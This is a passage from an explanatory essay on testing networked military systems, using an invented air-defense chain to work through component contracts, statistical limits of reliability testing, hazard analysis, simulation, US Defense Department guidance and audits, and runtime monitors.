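| Commander | The aid points out missing or conflicting data | Orders follow the rules of engagement | No; the aid's contract does not mention this |
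| Interceptor battery | The order names a track that is really hostile | The missile hits the object on that track | Only if everything upstream works |

Every part could meet its contract and the battery could still shoot down a friendly aircraft. The contracts still help, because engineers can find the gaps by reading them before connecting the equipment. For example, if the contractor's guarantee had used the fusion node's threshold, the retrained radar classifier would have failed the ordinary component test, because it put more friendly aircraft above 0.8.

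To write such contracts, each owner must know what the next part needs. The owners can close the gap between 0.8 and 0.9 by agreement, but the first row is different because no agreement among them limits what an enemy sends into the radar.

### Enforcing the assumption

Engineers can put a simple filter in front of a part that passes only inputs satisfying the part's assumption. In the invented chain, a filter could pass only fresh tracks to the second classifier and mark the rest "unknown". If 5 percent of tracks are stale, the classifier's false-hostile rate over all traffic drops from 0.595 to 0.095 percent. If stale tracks are equally common among enemies, the filter also keeps 5 percent of enemies from reaching the classifier, which then detects about 94 percent of all enemies instead of 99.

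A filter can check only what the message contains. If the fusion node stamps a late report with its arrival time, the filter will accept an old track as fresh. It also cannot detect that a fresh track has the wrong identity.

The braking example uses a neater kind of enforcement, in which the car's software takes the median of distance estimates from a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned model. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the median equals one of these two readings or lies between them, so it is accurate whatever the camera reports. The learned model therefore needs no guarantee in those conditions.

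Those conditions covered 35 percent of the simulated situations, so Vin and colleagues could use all their testing time on the other 65 percent. After eight hours, they had shown that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59 percent of cases, compared with 91.55 percent when they tested the whole system without the sensor guarantees. Their method had passed 91.55 percent within 15 minutes. For a drone flying along a wall in wind, eight hours of testing showed success in at least 99.81 percent of cases with the guarantees and 99.61 percent without them.

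Knowledge about components can therefore sometimes be more useful than extra tests of the whole system. These results hold only in simulation, and they depend on the makers' promises about their sensors. Vin and colleagues also knew every interface, but the owner of one part of a military network may not.

### Keeping the loop gain below 1

For feedback loops, the small-gain theorem supplies the extra argument that circular contracts need. It requires a limit on how strongly each part can respond to any input. If the product of these limits is below 1, the signals in the loop stay bounded.

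Let H be the highest number of hostile tracks so far and T the highest threat level so far. Suppose the fusion node's owner guarantees that H is at most 2 + 3T, and the decision aid's owner guarantees that T is at most 1 + 0.25H. Substituting the first limit into the second gives

T ≤ 1 + 0.25 × (2 + 3T) = 1.5 + 0.75T,

so T can never exceed 6. If the aid's owner can guarantee only 0.3 points per hostile track, the loop gain is 0.9 and the limit rises to 16. With the vendor's replacement model, at 0.4 points, the calculation gives no limit at all.

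Component tests can therefore check stability. The joint command could give each owner a share of the allowed gain, such as 3 for the node and 0.25 for the aid, and reject any update whose gain exceeds that share. A delay in the loop does not affect the result, because it changes a signal's timing but not its size.

The limit is hard to guarantee for every input. A language model may respond mildly to 1,000 test cases and then raise the threat level sharply because of one phrase in an intelligence note. A few lines of ordinary code after the model can cap its threat level at 1 + 0.25H. Engineers then have to prove that the limit holds for those lines instead of for the model.

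The theorem is also conservative, meaning that a loop can fail this check and still be stable. It does not account for whether a response adds to a disturbance or corrects it, so it would not certify even the stable version of the station-keeping drone.

### Isolating a function

A function with few inputs, no memory and no hidden connections behaves the same way wherever it is installed, and testers may be able to try every input. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) estimates that, for software that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags, a modest 32-core computer could test all of the roughly 134 million (2²⁷) input combinations within 24 hours.

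A launch interlock could be this small. It might allow a missile to fire only if an officer has turned a key, the launcher is ready and the target has not given a valid IFF reply. Littlewood and Strigini recommended putting safety functions in separate, simple subsystems for this reason, though they noted a trend in aviation toward combining all of an aircraft's software on a few large computers.

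Exhaustive tests would show that the interlock obeys its rule. But if an upstream fault drops the friendly aircraft's IFF reply, the interlock will correctly follow the rule and permit the shot.

### How many clean trials

Most learned components are too complicated to test exhaustively, so testers must rely on samples. If a component fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also use it to put an upper bound on the rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

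| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2 days |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 5.7 years |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion | 5,700 years |

One failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. After 300 trials with one failure, testers can claim a failure rate below about 1.6 percent, rather than the 1 percent they could claim with none. If they repair the fault, their earlier trials were of a different version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long failure-free run of the repaired software gives confidence that the repair did not.

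A computer can replay recordings much faster than one a minute, but the trials also have to be independent. A radar that turns every four seconds gets 900 echoes an hour from each aircraft, so 3 million echoes could come from about 3,300 hours of flight. Successive echoes from one aircraft look much alike, so a classifier that labels one correctly will probably label the next correctly too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if trials may be correlated like this, a long run without failures can support much weaker claims than if they were independent. Replaying a recording adds no evidence if the classifier always labels it the same way.

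Other shortcuts can make a result look better than it is. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns against choosing a classifier's threshold after the test. If the highest hostility score for any friendly aircraft in the test was 0.88, a threshold of 0.9 guarantees that none of those aircraft is labeled hostile, but a new one still could be. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records that count failures without noting their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. Testers of an air-defense classifier should therefore count friendly aircraft labeled hostile separately from missed enemies.

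### What a clean record is worth

A clean record is still useful evidence, but its strength depends on the failure rates being compared. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test result should shift the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate. For rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, 520 independent trials without a failure divide the odds of the higher rate by about 14, which is stronger evidence than a single failure would be. For rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same record divides the odds of the higher rate by only about 1.3, so it barely distinguishes them.

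Making tests harder can provide more evidence than running more of them. Suppose a tester designs a scenario that an unsafe model would fail 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent. Passing it once divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that a model would have to pass about 4,400 routine trials to provide as much evidence, if an unsafe model failed one in a thousand and a safe one failed half as often. For the classifier, a good scenario might be a friendly aircraft descending steeply without an IFF reply. But the tester has to know how well the scenario separates safe models from unsafe ones, and failing it is weak evidence that a model is unsafe if nearly every model fails it.

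### The limits for very rare failures

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for the failure rates that civil aviation demands. They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

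Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method. If a program has run for t hours without failing and an assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t / (t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. To conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that it has an even chance of lasting a million more, an assessor has to believe it is that reliable almost from the start.

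Both papers considered using several separately written versions of a program, but this approach runs into the same limit. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and that two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about 1,000 times as often as if their failures were independent, yet a century of testing would have a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can show that very reliable versions don't fail independently, but can never show that they do.

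They allowed an exception for systems that rarely have to act and that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months, or to 16 days with one input a month. A battery's launch logic may come close to qualifying because firing orders are rare, but a classifier that scores hundreds of tracks every few seconds does not.

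Military requirements may also be easier to meet. Littlewood and Strigini note that armed forces often accept lower safety standards than civil operators because a simple, conservative design may leave them exposed to the enemy. An error rate of one in a million, which 3 million independent trials could support, might then be acceptable, even if it allowed a few errors in a campaign the size of Iraq in 2003.

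### Later answers

Although faster computers now let testers run very many trials on simulated hardware, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and say that their basic message still holds. With that many trials, errors in the test equipment, or in the program that checks each answer, become a more serious concern than the number of trials. They deny having set a fixed numerical limit, which would be absurd for systems ranging from a few lines of code to an air traffic control network.

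Littlewood and Strigini's later paper *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) combines a program's record of failure-free operation with an assessor's confidence that the program contains no faults. If there is a good chance that the program is fault-free, a modest record can support a forecast of long failure-free operation. This approach could suit a small interlock, but it is less suited to a learned classifier, because hardly anyone expects one to be right about every possible input.

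*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers another approach, which allows for failures during testing. As testers find failures, the method calculates an upper limit on the probability that the next input will reveal a new one, and they stop testing once that limit is low enough. The method requires independent inputs from one unchanging distribution, a condition that an enemy would have strong reason to violate.

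The certificate itself may also be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, supposes that 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have an accident rate of one in 10 million flights, as claimed, but 10 percent turn out to have a rate of one in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or one in a thousand. Nearly all of it comes from the models whose certificates were wrong, so making the good models safer would hardly help. A separate, more modest argument would. If an assessor could be sure that even a wrongly certified model crashes no more than once in 10,000 flights, the risk would fall to about one in 100,000.

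### Counting configurations

Even perfect tests of every part would not show which parts work together. If ten systems each have four versions in service, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. Testing them all at one per hour would take about 120 years.

Ten systems with four versions each can be combined in about a million ways, but they have far fewer pairs to test. The ten systems form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of versions, for a total of 720. One test of all ten systems covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. Testers choose the tests with a covering array, a table in which each row is a test and every combination up to a chosen size appears in at least one row. Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, recommend such arrays for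 the middle stages of testing, between exhaustive tests of small components and a few realistic tests of the whole system.

Pairwise tests can miss a fault that occurs only when three particular versions are combined. There are 7,680 such triples, and a random configuration has a one in 64 chance of containing a given one. Thirty random configurations have only about a 38 percent chance of including it. Covering every triple takes at least 64 tests, and this lower bound quadruples with each additional system that a fault involves.

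The numbers also grow quickly as the network changes. One new version of a single system adds 36 pairs and 262,144 complete combinations. Giving each system an on/off setting raises the total to more than a billion combinations, but only 2,880 pairs. Testing a pair can still miss its fault, which may appear only under heavy load or when a message arrives late.

### What component tests do well

Component tests are the easiest way to find many defects. Lanus and colleagues point out that a small part has fewer possible inputs, and that testers can often automate both running the test and checking the answer. If a classifier fails one time in ten, 29 trials have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one failure. Finding the same defect in a joint exercise would tie up ships, aircraft and crews, and engineers would then have to work out which part had caused the failure.

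A component test can also rule a part out. If a classifier mislabels a tenth of friendly aircraft under ideal conditions, a buyer can reject it without knowing anything about the rest of the network. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because good performance in service also depends on the other parts.

Analyzing the whole network requires numbers, such as error rates, delays and gains, that are practical to measure only by testing its parts. For example, if the contractor had published the second classifier's error rates on both fresh and stale tracks, the joint command could have predicted the stale-track problem by hand. Lanus and colleagues consider it an open question how well results from individual tasks predict the success of a whole mission.

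### A model certificate

A proper certificate for the second classifier might read as follows.

> We tested version 4.2 of the track classifier at a hostile threshold of 0.9, fixed before the test. It labeled 10 of 10,000 friendly aircraft hostile and missed 5 of 500 enemy aircraft and missiles. Each object came from a separate flight. For the same mix of objects, these results support a false-hostile rate below 0.17 percent and a miss rate below 2.1 percent, each at 95 percent confidence. Seven of the ten false labels were among the 1,000 friendly aircraft in steep descent. All tracks in the test were less than four seconds old, with one track per object, correct time stamps and no jamming. We did not test civilian aircraft, stale tracks or deliberate deception. This certificate covers only version 4.2 at this threshold. It does not cover the accuracy of tracks from other systems, what those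 systems or their operators do with the labels, or how many friendly aircraft the network may engage.

A buyer can compare this certificate with the fusion node's specification and notice that the node may send stale tracks. The warning about steep descents would matter to anyone planning to put a battery near an airfield. A certificate that listed only "99.9 percent accurate" would give the buyer no reason to look for either problem.

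### What a rival could infer

Suppose that Red, a navy from the earlier alert example, uses this classifier and shows the certificate to its rival, Blue, but keeps the rest of its network secret. Blue wants to know how likely Red is to shoot down a Blue patrol aircraft by mistake.

If Blue believes that the test took place as described, it can infer that the classifier is reasonably good at separating Red's own aircraft from the enemy recordings Red used. Blue also learns which conditions Red did not test. Red may be reluctant to publish an honest certificate, because an attacker could use that information to decide where to look for weaknesses.

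Blue cannot infer an error rate for its own patrols from Red's test, because the test used friendly and enemy aircraft, and a Blue aircraft on a peaceful patrol is neither. Red's engineers may even have used recordings of such patrols as examples of enemies, in which case the test would count labeling one hostile as correct.

Blue also cannot tell what happens after a hostile label. If 4,000 aircraft pass and the false-hostile rate is 0.17 percent, the classifier mislabels about seven of them. A network that requires a second sensor and an officer's approval might fire on none of the seven, while one that fires automatically might fire on all of them. If Red's tracks are often stale, the classifier could produce hundreds of false labels, and the certificate would still be accurate.

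Blue also has to consider how Red selected the result. A classifier with a 1 percent failure rate has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If Red tested 20 such classifiers, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one passed, and Red could publish only that result. Even if Blue's inspectors ran the test themselves, Red could install a different version afterward.

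Strigini's calculation shows that a better score would help little if the certificate might not apply in service. Suppose Blue thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it does not apply, and that the false-hostile rate would then be 10 percent. With a certified rate of 0.17 percent, Blue's overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.17% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.2 percent. If Red reduced its certified rate to zero, Blue's estimate would fall only to 1 percent.

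A guarantee that assumes nothing about the rest of the network is far more useful to a rival. If Blue's inspectors could confirm that no launcher can fire unless a person turns a physical key, and that no other circuit can bypass the key, Blue would know that Red's software cannot launch a missile by itself, however the secret network behaves, but would not know what Red's screens show the person holding the key.

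## Testing the assembled system

A component's certificate is useful only if the other systems supply the inputs assumed in the certification. Engineers can check this by analyzing a diagram of the system, simulating it, linking real equipment in laboratories, or running exercises with the force at sea or in the field. Each method is more realistic than the one before but costs more per trial, so testers can try fewer situations.

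### Hazard analysis before any test

The computer scientist Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even when every part works as specified. It needs only a description of who controls what, so engineers can use it before anyone builds the system. They first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous situations that could cause them. They then draw each controller, the commands it gives and the information it gets back. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous, and then why a controller might give it anyway.

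In the invented air-defense chain, one loss is the death of a friendly aircrew, and one command is the commander's order to engage. In STPA, a command can be unsafe in four ways.

| How the order can be unsafe | Example in the chain |
|---|---|
| The commander does not give it when the network needs it | False tracks fill the top of the aid's list, and the commander never gets to the real missile |
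| The commander gives it when no one should fire | A friendly aircraft's IFF reply has attached to a duplicate track |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The track number in the order now belongs to another object |
| It ends too soon or stays in force too long | The aircraft identifies itself after the order, but nobody withdraws the order |

The fusion node can reassign a track number before an order that uses it reaches the battery. For example, the node is following an enemy missile as track 417 when the commander orders the battery to engage 417. Before the order arrives, the node determines that track 388, reported by a ship, is the same missile. It keeps 388 and reassigns 417 to the next new object, a friendly aircraft that has not yet answered IFF. The battery then fires at the aircraft. The node kept one track per object, the aid ranked a real threat first, the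 commander followed the rules, and the battery hit the object assigned to the track number it received.

Once analysts have found this problem on paper, it is easy to fix. The joint command could forbid the node from reusing a number for several hours, or the order could include the target's position so that the battery can reject a mismatch.

A similar mix-up may have contributed to a real disaster in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner's track number changed during the encounter, and its old number went to a military aircraft descending elsewhere. Some analysts think the captain asked about the old number and got an answer about the military aircraft. That would help explain why the crew believed the climbing airliner was diving toward them.

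STPA has also found previously unknown hazards in a real weapon system. By Leveson's account, a small team applied it to the US ballistic missile defense system, looking for ways the system might launch an interceptor by accident. They found so many that the government delayed fielding the system by about six months to fix them. In some of the scenarios, every component was working as its designers intended.

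The method does not estimate how often a hazard will occur, and analysts can examine only the relationships they know about. If Postol is right about the false missile tracks of 2003, radars affected one another through stray echoes, an interaction few people would have included in a control diagram.

### Simulation

A simulation replaces each constituent system with software that imitates it. Engineers can run thousands of simulated battles overnight and change the systems' versions, settings and links from one run to the next. They can also find effects that depend on load or timing, which are hard to see in a diagram.

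Suppose three radars each report every aircraft once every four seconds, which gives the fusion node 0.75 reports per aircraft per second. The node can process 150 reports per second, so its owner certifies it for 200 aircraft. But the decision aid triggers one extra sensor look per second at each unidentified aircraft. If a fifth of the aircraft are unidentified, the average rises to 0.95 reports per aircraft per second, and the node can handle only 157 aircraft.

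With 170 aircraft in the air, reports arrive at the node 11.5 a second faster than it can process them. After a minute, 690 reports are waiting, and each new one takes 4.6 seconds to reach the front of the queue, by which time the radar has completed another turn. The delay may leave more aircraft unidentified, in which case the aid requests even more looks.

Engineers who suspected this problem could calculate the limit by hand, but a simulation can reveal it even if they don't, provided that the simulated aid also requests extra looks. If the simulation leaves out an interaction, engineers won't see its effects no matter how many battles they run. Owners may also supply only a simplified model of their system, or one based on an older version.

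The tools for testing connected AI systems are still immature. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) describes a framework for automating the Department of Defense's AI tests. The center concluded that such tools need more research before they can handle a system's interactions with people and with other AI systems that change over time.

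### A designed experiment on a rescue vessel

Even fast simulations cannot cover every combination of conditions, so testers have to choose which combinations to run. In a designed experiment, they change several factors at once, following a table that lets them estimate each factor's average effect from a small number of runs.

Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues, in *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors* (2025), tried this on a simulated autonomous vessel from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. The vessel's job was to spot a ship in distress. The researchers chose 12 factors. Three described the weather (wind speed, wave height and visibility), four described the distressed ship (position, heading, speed and size), and five were settings of the rescue vessel, such as its search range and camera resolution.

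The researchers ran 16 of the 4,096 possible combinations of two values per factor. They then tried five values for each of six factors (the three weather factors and the other ship's position, heading and speed), which took 25 runs per camera setting instead of the 15,625 needed to cover every combination. The vessel missed the ship in seven of 25 runs with the high-resolution camera and in one with the low-resolution camera, although a buyer who tested the cameras separately might well have chosen the high-resolution one.

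The researchers next picked one suspicious combination for each camera and varied the six factors slightly around it, in eight runs. One run failed with the low-resolution camera and six with the high-resolution camera. Changing one factor at a time from the ideal settings would have revealed none of the failures. The whole study took 259 runs, whereas testing every combination of the chosen values would have taken 52,315.

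The small tables also missed some effects. For one group of eight runs, six of which had failed, the researchers later ran all 64 combinations, and 40 failed. The failure rates were similar, at 75 and 63 percent, but the full set showed that some effects depended on combinations of several factors. The two successful runs in the group of eight were the only ones with both the lighter wind and flat water. Both also put the ship at the shorter distance, so the researchers could not tell from them whether the vessel would have found a more distant ship in the same weather.

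The low-resolution failure was extremely local. All runs failed when the researchers moved the factors by 0.08 percent of their ranges from the failing combination, and none failed at 0.16 percent. Haugen and colleagues put the probability of failure in the surrounding area at 0.8 to 1.6 percent, but this compares widths along a single factor. If the failing region is about equally narrow in all six directions, it fills less than one part in ten billion of that area, and one of eight runs would be extremely unlikely to hit it by chance. More likely, there are many such regions or the simulator has a numerical quirk. A developer would need to know which before changing the vessel.

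The researchers counted a failure as emergent if it was not intuitive, so the label depends partly on what their experts expected. They also set the other ship's movements as inputs, which makes the study closer to a very thorough component test than to an integrated test. The study is good evidence that designed experiments find failures with little testing. But in a network whose members respond to one another, combinations of three or more conditions may matter most, and small test tables cover those combinations least well.

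### Real combat systems linked on shore

In the late 1990s the US Navy began linking real combat systems at shore sites in a test bed called the Distributed Engineering Plant. Ships' systems had been working badly together, and software problems had kept two cruisers, the Hue City and the Vicksburg, from deploying on schedule.

Each site runs the same combat-system software as a ship at sea. A shared simulation supplies the positions of aircraft and missiles, and simulated sensors convert these into what each ship's radar would report. The combat systems then exchange data-link messages as they would in a battle. The engineers know where each simulated aircraft is and whose it is, so they can compare this with what every ship's screen shows. If two ships identify the same aircraft differently, the engineers can search the recorded messages for the point where the identities diverged.

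Even a small version of such a test bed would have caught the problem with the retrained radar classifier in the hypothetical chain. Testers would only have needed to replay the recordings of friendly aircraft, without IFF replies, through the real classifier and fusion node, and count the node's hostile labels.

But the sensor inputs are still simulated, so stray echoes and jamming appear only if someone programs them. Engineers also maintain the equipment, so it will not have chronic faults like those on the Gettysburg unless they add some. Real combat systems usually run in real time, so a two-week test can cover at most 336 hours of battle.

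Testers can combine real and simulated elements in live, virtual and constructive testing. Live means real people using real equipment, virtual means real people using simulators, and constructive means simulated people using simulated equipment. For example, a real battery crew could face a raid of 100 simulated missiles while one real aircraft flies past. Testers could then observe the crew's real decisions without launching 100 missiles.

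### Live exercises

An exercise adds real weather, worn equipment and tired crews. It can expose misunderstandings between people, such as the 2003 misunderstanding over the order "ready", and it can show whether a new watch team learns of a fault the previous team knew about.

But an exercise provides few trials. If 200 friendly aircraft fly past the invented chain while stale tracks have raised its false-hostile rate to 0.595 percent, there is still a 30 percent chance that the network labels none of them hostile. The exercise also tests only the configuration present. Crews cannot fire at friendly aircraft, and commanders may hold back jamming or secret radar modes that they would use in a war.

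Exercises also take ships and time that operations need, as when the Truman's strike group cut its ten-day exercise to two days. Someone also has to act on the problems exercises reveal, such as the simulated Patriot attacks on friendly aircraft before 2003.

### Why the test is never finished

In 2010, Judith Dahmann, a systems engineer at the MITRE Corporation, and colleagues described why tests of a system of systems are hard to organize even when suitable methods exist. One reason is that the component systems are developed on different schedules. Their owners can either wait until every new version is ready, which delays the fastest programs, or test new versions of some systems with old versions of others.

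Suppose the vendor in the invented chain replaces the language model every three weeks. With two new classifiers and one new fusion node each year, that makes about 20 software changes a year, or one every two and a half weeks. If an integrated test takes eight weeks from setup to final report, the report will describe an outdated version of the network.

This is harder to fix because no single organization owns the whole system. The contractor gets paid if the classifier meets its own specification, and the joint command cannot reject the classifier on the grounds that the network performs badly. As with the stale tracks, the best repair may be to a component whose owner has no problem to solve and no money for the work.

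Dahmann and colleagues recommended focusing on the changes that pose the greatest risk to the mission and collecting evidence continuously, including from operations. For the hypothetical chain, this could mean running a fixed set of simulated battles after every update and using the test bed only for changes that affect what one system sends another. Commanders would also need to know which combinations nobody has tested.

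A new use for a system can also make earlier test results outdated, even if its software hasn't changed. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. When an autonomous system is given a new use, testers have to show that it can adapt, because it may have no operator to make the adjustments.

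### What American guidance asks for

In 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published test frameworks for AI. They treat systems integration as a separate area of testing, alongside the model, its human users and operational use. A model can therefore pass its own evaluation and still need testing with the equipment around it.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) made some of this mandatory for operational tests, which check whether a system works in realistic conditions. Testers had to evaluate each AI model with its human users and the rest of the system, consider the combined results if there were several models, and characterize emergent behavior. They also had to combine live tests with simulation to explore failures safely.

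The manual defines emergent behavior as unexpected behavior that arises from interactions of simple components "within a complex AI system". Read narrowly, the definition covers interactions inside the decision aid but not those between the aid and the fusion node. It also excludes any interaction an engineer has predicted.

The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025), which offers advice for testers during development, lists emergent behavior among the subjects they must examine to avoid costly rework. The department also warns in it that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that frequent configuration changes make it harder to generalize from any one test.

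The autonomous systems guidebook, published that September, deals most directly with integration. The Department of Defense warns in it of subsystems that "appear to perform well separately" but become ineffective or inconsistent when connected. Data that arrives late over links can make this worse. The department also wants testers to check whether independently developed systems can act together, not just exchange information. It suggests 13 methods for these problems, including STPA and live, virtual and constructive testing. It estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions, so testers have to sample them.

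None of these documents fully covers the language-model decision aid in the invented chain. The 2024 manual excluded generative AI until test procedures for it matured. The September guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act. The February guidebook covers large language models, but the department left emerging issues in testing generative AI to later editions. Testers would have the least settled guidance for the aid, which may be the part of the chain that changes most often and is hardest to predict.

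American, Indian, European and Chinese experts have also looked for common test methods. According to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), they spent nearly two years on a white paper about testing weapons and related systems with significant AI components. The talks were unofficial, so the paper binds no government. Agreed methods could still help one country interpret another's test results, although they would not reveal which configuration the other country uses.

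### Rule-based software

In the February guidebook, the Department of Defense regards AI built from human-written rules as "just software". The department sees no unique difficulty in inferring a system's behavior from that of such a component, and considers standard software tests sufficient.

There is a good case for treating rule-based AI differently from large neural networks, because engineers can often prove limits on what a written rule will do but can rarely do so for a large network. The department may mean only that rule-based AI poses no difficulties beyond those of ordinary software, which is true.

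But those ordinary difficulties include emergent behavior. The booksellers' price spiral, the 2010 flash crash, the loss of the Tornado and the two navies' climb to full alert all involved rules written by people, and none required machine learning.

Readable rules help predict how two components will interact only if someone has read the rules of both, and in a system of systems no one may have done so. Replacing the neural network in the radar classifier with written rules would make the classifier easier to analyze, but the program manager would still have to test it with the fusion node.

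### How far practice follows the guidance

In *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's Responsible AI program. The program is meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, and its six basic tenets include oversight, testing and monitoring.

GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. That is probably a good sign, since every system has such risks and the other four teams had identified none. Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously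 after deployment, which is more worrying. Without monitoring, they might not notice when a change in a connected system made their own perform worse.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. The survey ran from June to August 2025, and GAO cautioned that ten projects cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 by February 2026. The survey measured support for the tenets, which are broader than any test procedure, and it ended before the September guidebook came out. It therefore provides little evidence of how many programs test their AI with the systems around it.

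*Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), Bot Mutiny's blog post about the GAO report, describes two answers that bear on integration. A Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where much of the work on real sensors and weapons takes place. An Air Force respondent said that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Without this information, the owners of neighboring systems will struggle to write down what they can safely assume about the models.

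This work also has few people to coordinate it. The division running the program had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The Responsible AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, EconoTimes reports, and officials in four parts of the department said collaboration could have helped with problems they faced during that time. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem. However, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", NPR reports.

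Independent oversight of weapon testing has shrunk more sharply. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work before troops depend on them. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office had 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June, and 45 in January 2026. The number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, but the number of programs per civilian post still rose from about three to nearly four.

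Some of the remaining staff now oversee more programs, or programs in fields where they lack expertise, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). This is a particular problem for integrated tests because the office divides its staff by type of warfare, while a network like the hypothetical one spans the air, naval and land sections. The land section shrank from 19 posts to five.

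In February 2026 the office's list covered only 15 of roughly 110 programs in a fast-track process for fielding new equipment, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The military services can still test the other programs themselves, but a service that tests its own part of a network has less reason to look for problems in parts that belong to others.

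## Limiting interactions in operation

Some interactions will reach the field untested because nobody thought of them or because a system changed recently. Armed forces can still limit the damage with rules that work even if nobody foresaw the particular failure. Each rule has drawbacks and adds another part to the network.

### Switching to something simpler

A runtime monitor is a small program that checks a more complicated one while it runs. If the inputs fall outside the tested range, the monitor switches control to a simpler function that engineers have verified more thoroughly.

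With a correction strength of 2 per second, the drone that keeps station beside a ship becomes unstable once its position data are more than 0.785 seconds old. A monitor could read the time stamp on each position report and switch to a backup controller with a strength of 0.5 per second when the data are more than 0.6 seconds old. The backup stays stable with data up to 3.1 seconds old, but takes about four times as long to bring the drone back into place. The monitor responds only to the age of the data, so it works equally well whether the delay comes from jamming, an overloaded link or a bad software update.

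The monitor has to switch to the backup while the main controller is still stable, so that the backup starts with a small error. It also needs a rule for switching back, because if the delay fluctuates around 0.6 seconds, the drone could alternate rapidly between two controllers that engineers tested only separately. Like the filter for stale tracks, the monitor depends on correct time stamps.

Tested bounds are harder to define for a learned model. Suppose a classifier uses ten measurements, and engineers divide the range of each into four bands. That gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, so a test on 10,000 aircraft covers at most 1 percent of them. A monitor that checks each measurement separately would accept all the untested combinations, but one that accepts only tested combinations might hand over control constantly.

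The backup also has to be safe. A drone in trouble can climb away from the ship and hover. A missile battery has no safe equivalent, because holding fire protects friendly aircraft but exposes whatever the battery is defending.

### Slowing a loop down

A rate limit caps how much an output can change in a given time. In the invented air-defense chain, the vendor's replacement language model raised the loop gain between the decision aid and the fusion node to 1.2. A false alarm of one threat point would then grow to about 32 points in ten trips around the loop, or 40 seconds. If a rate limit let the aid raise the threat level by at most 0.5 points per trip, the total after 40 seconds would be at most 6 points.

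While the limit applies, each trip adds as much as the one before, so the effective gain is 1 instead of 1.2. The threat level still climbs, but a person has more time to notice. A real attack also takes longer to register. If the threat level should rise by 10 points, the limit delays the full rise by 80 seconds, which is longer than the 74 seconds a cruise missile takes to cover its last 20 kilometers.

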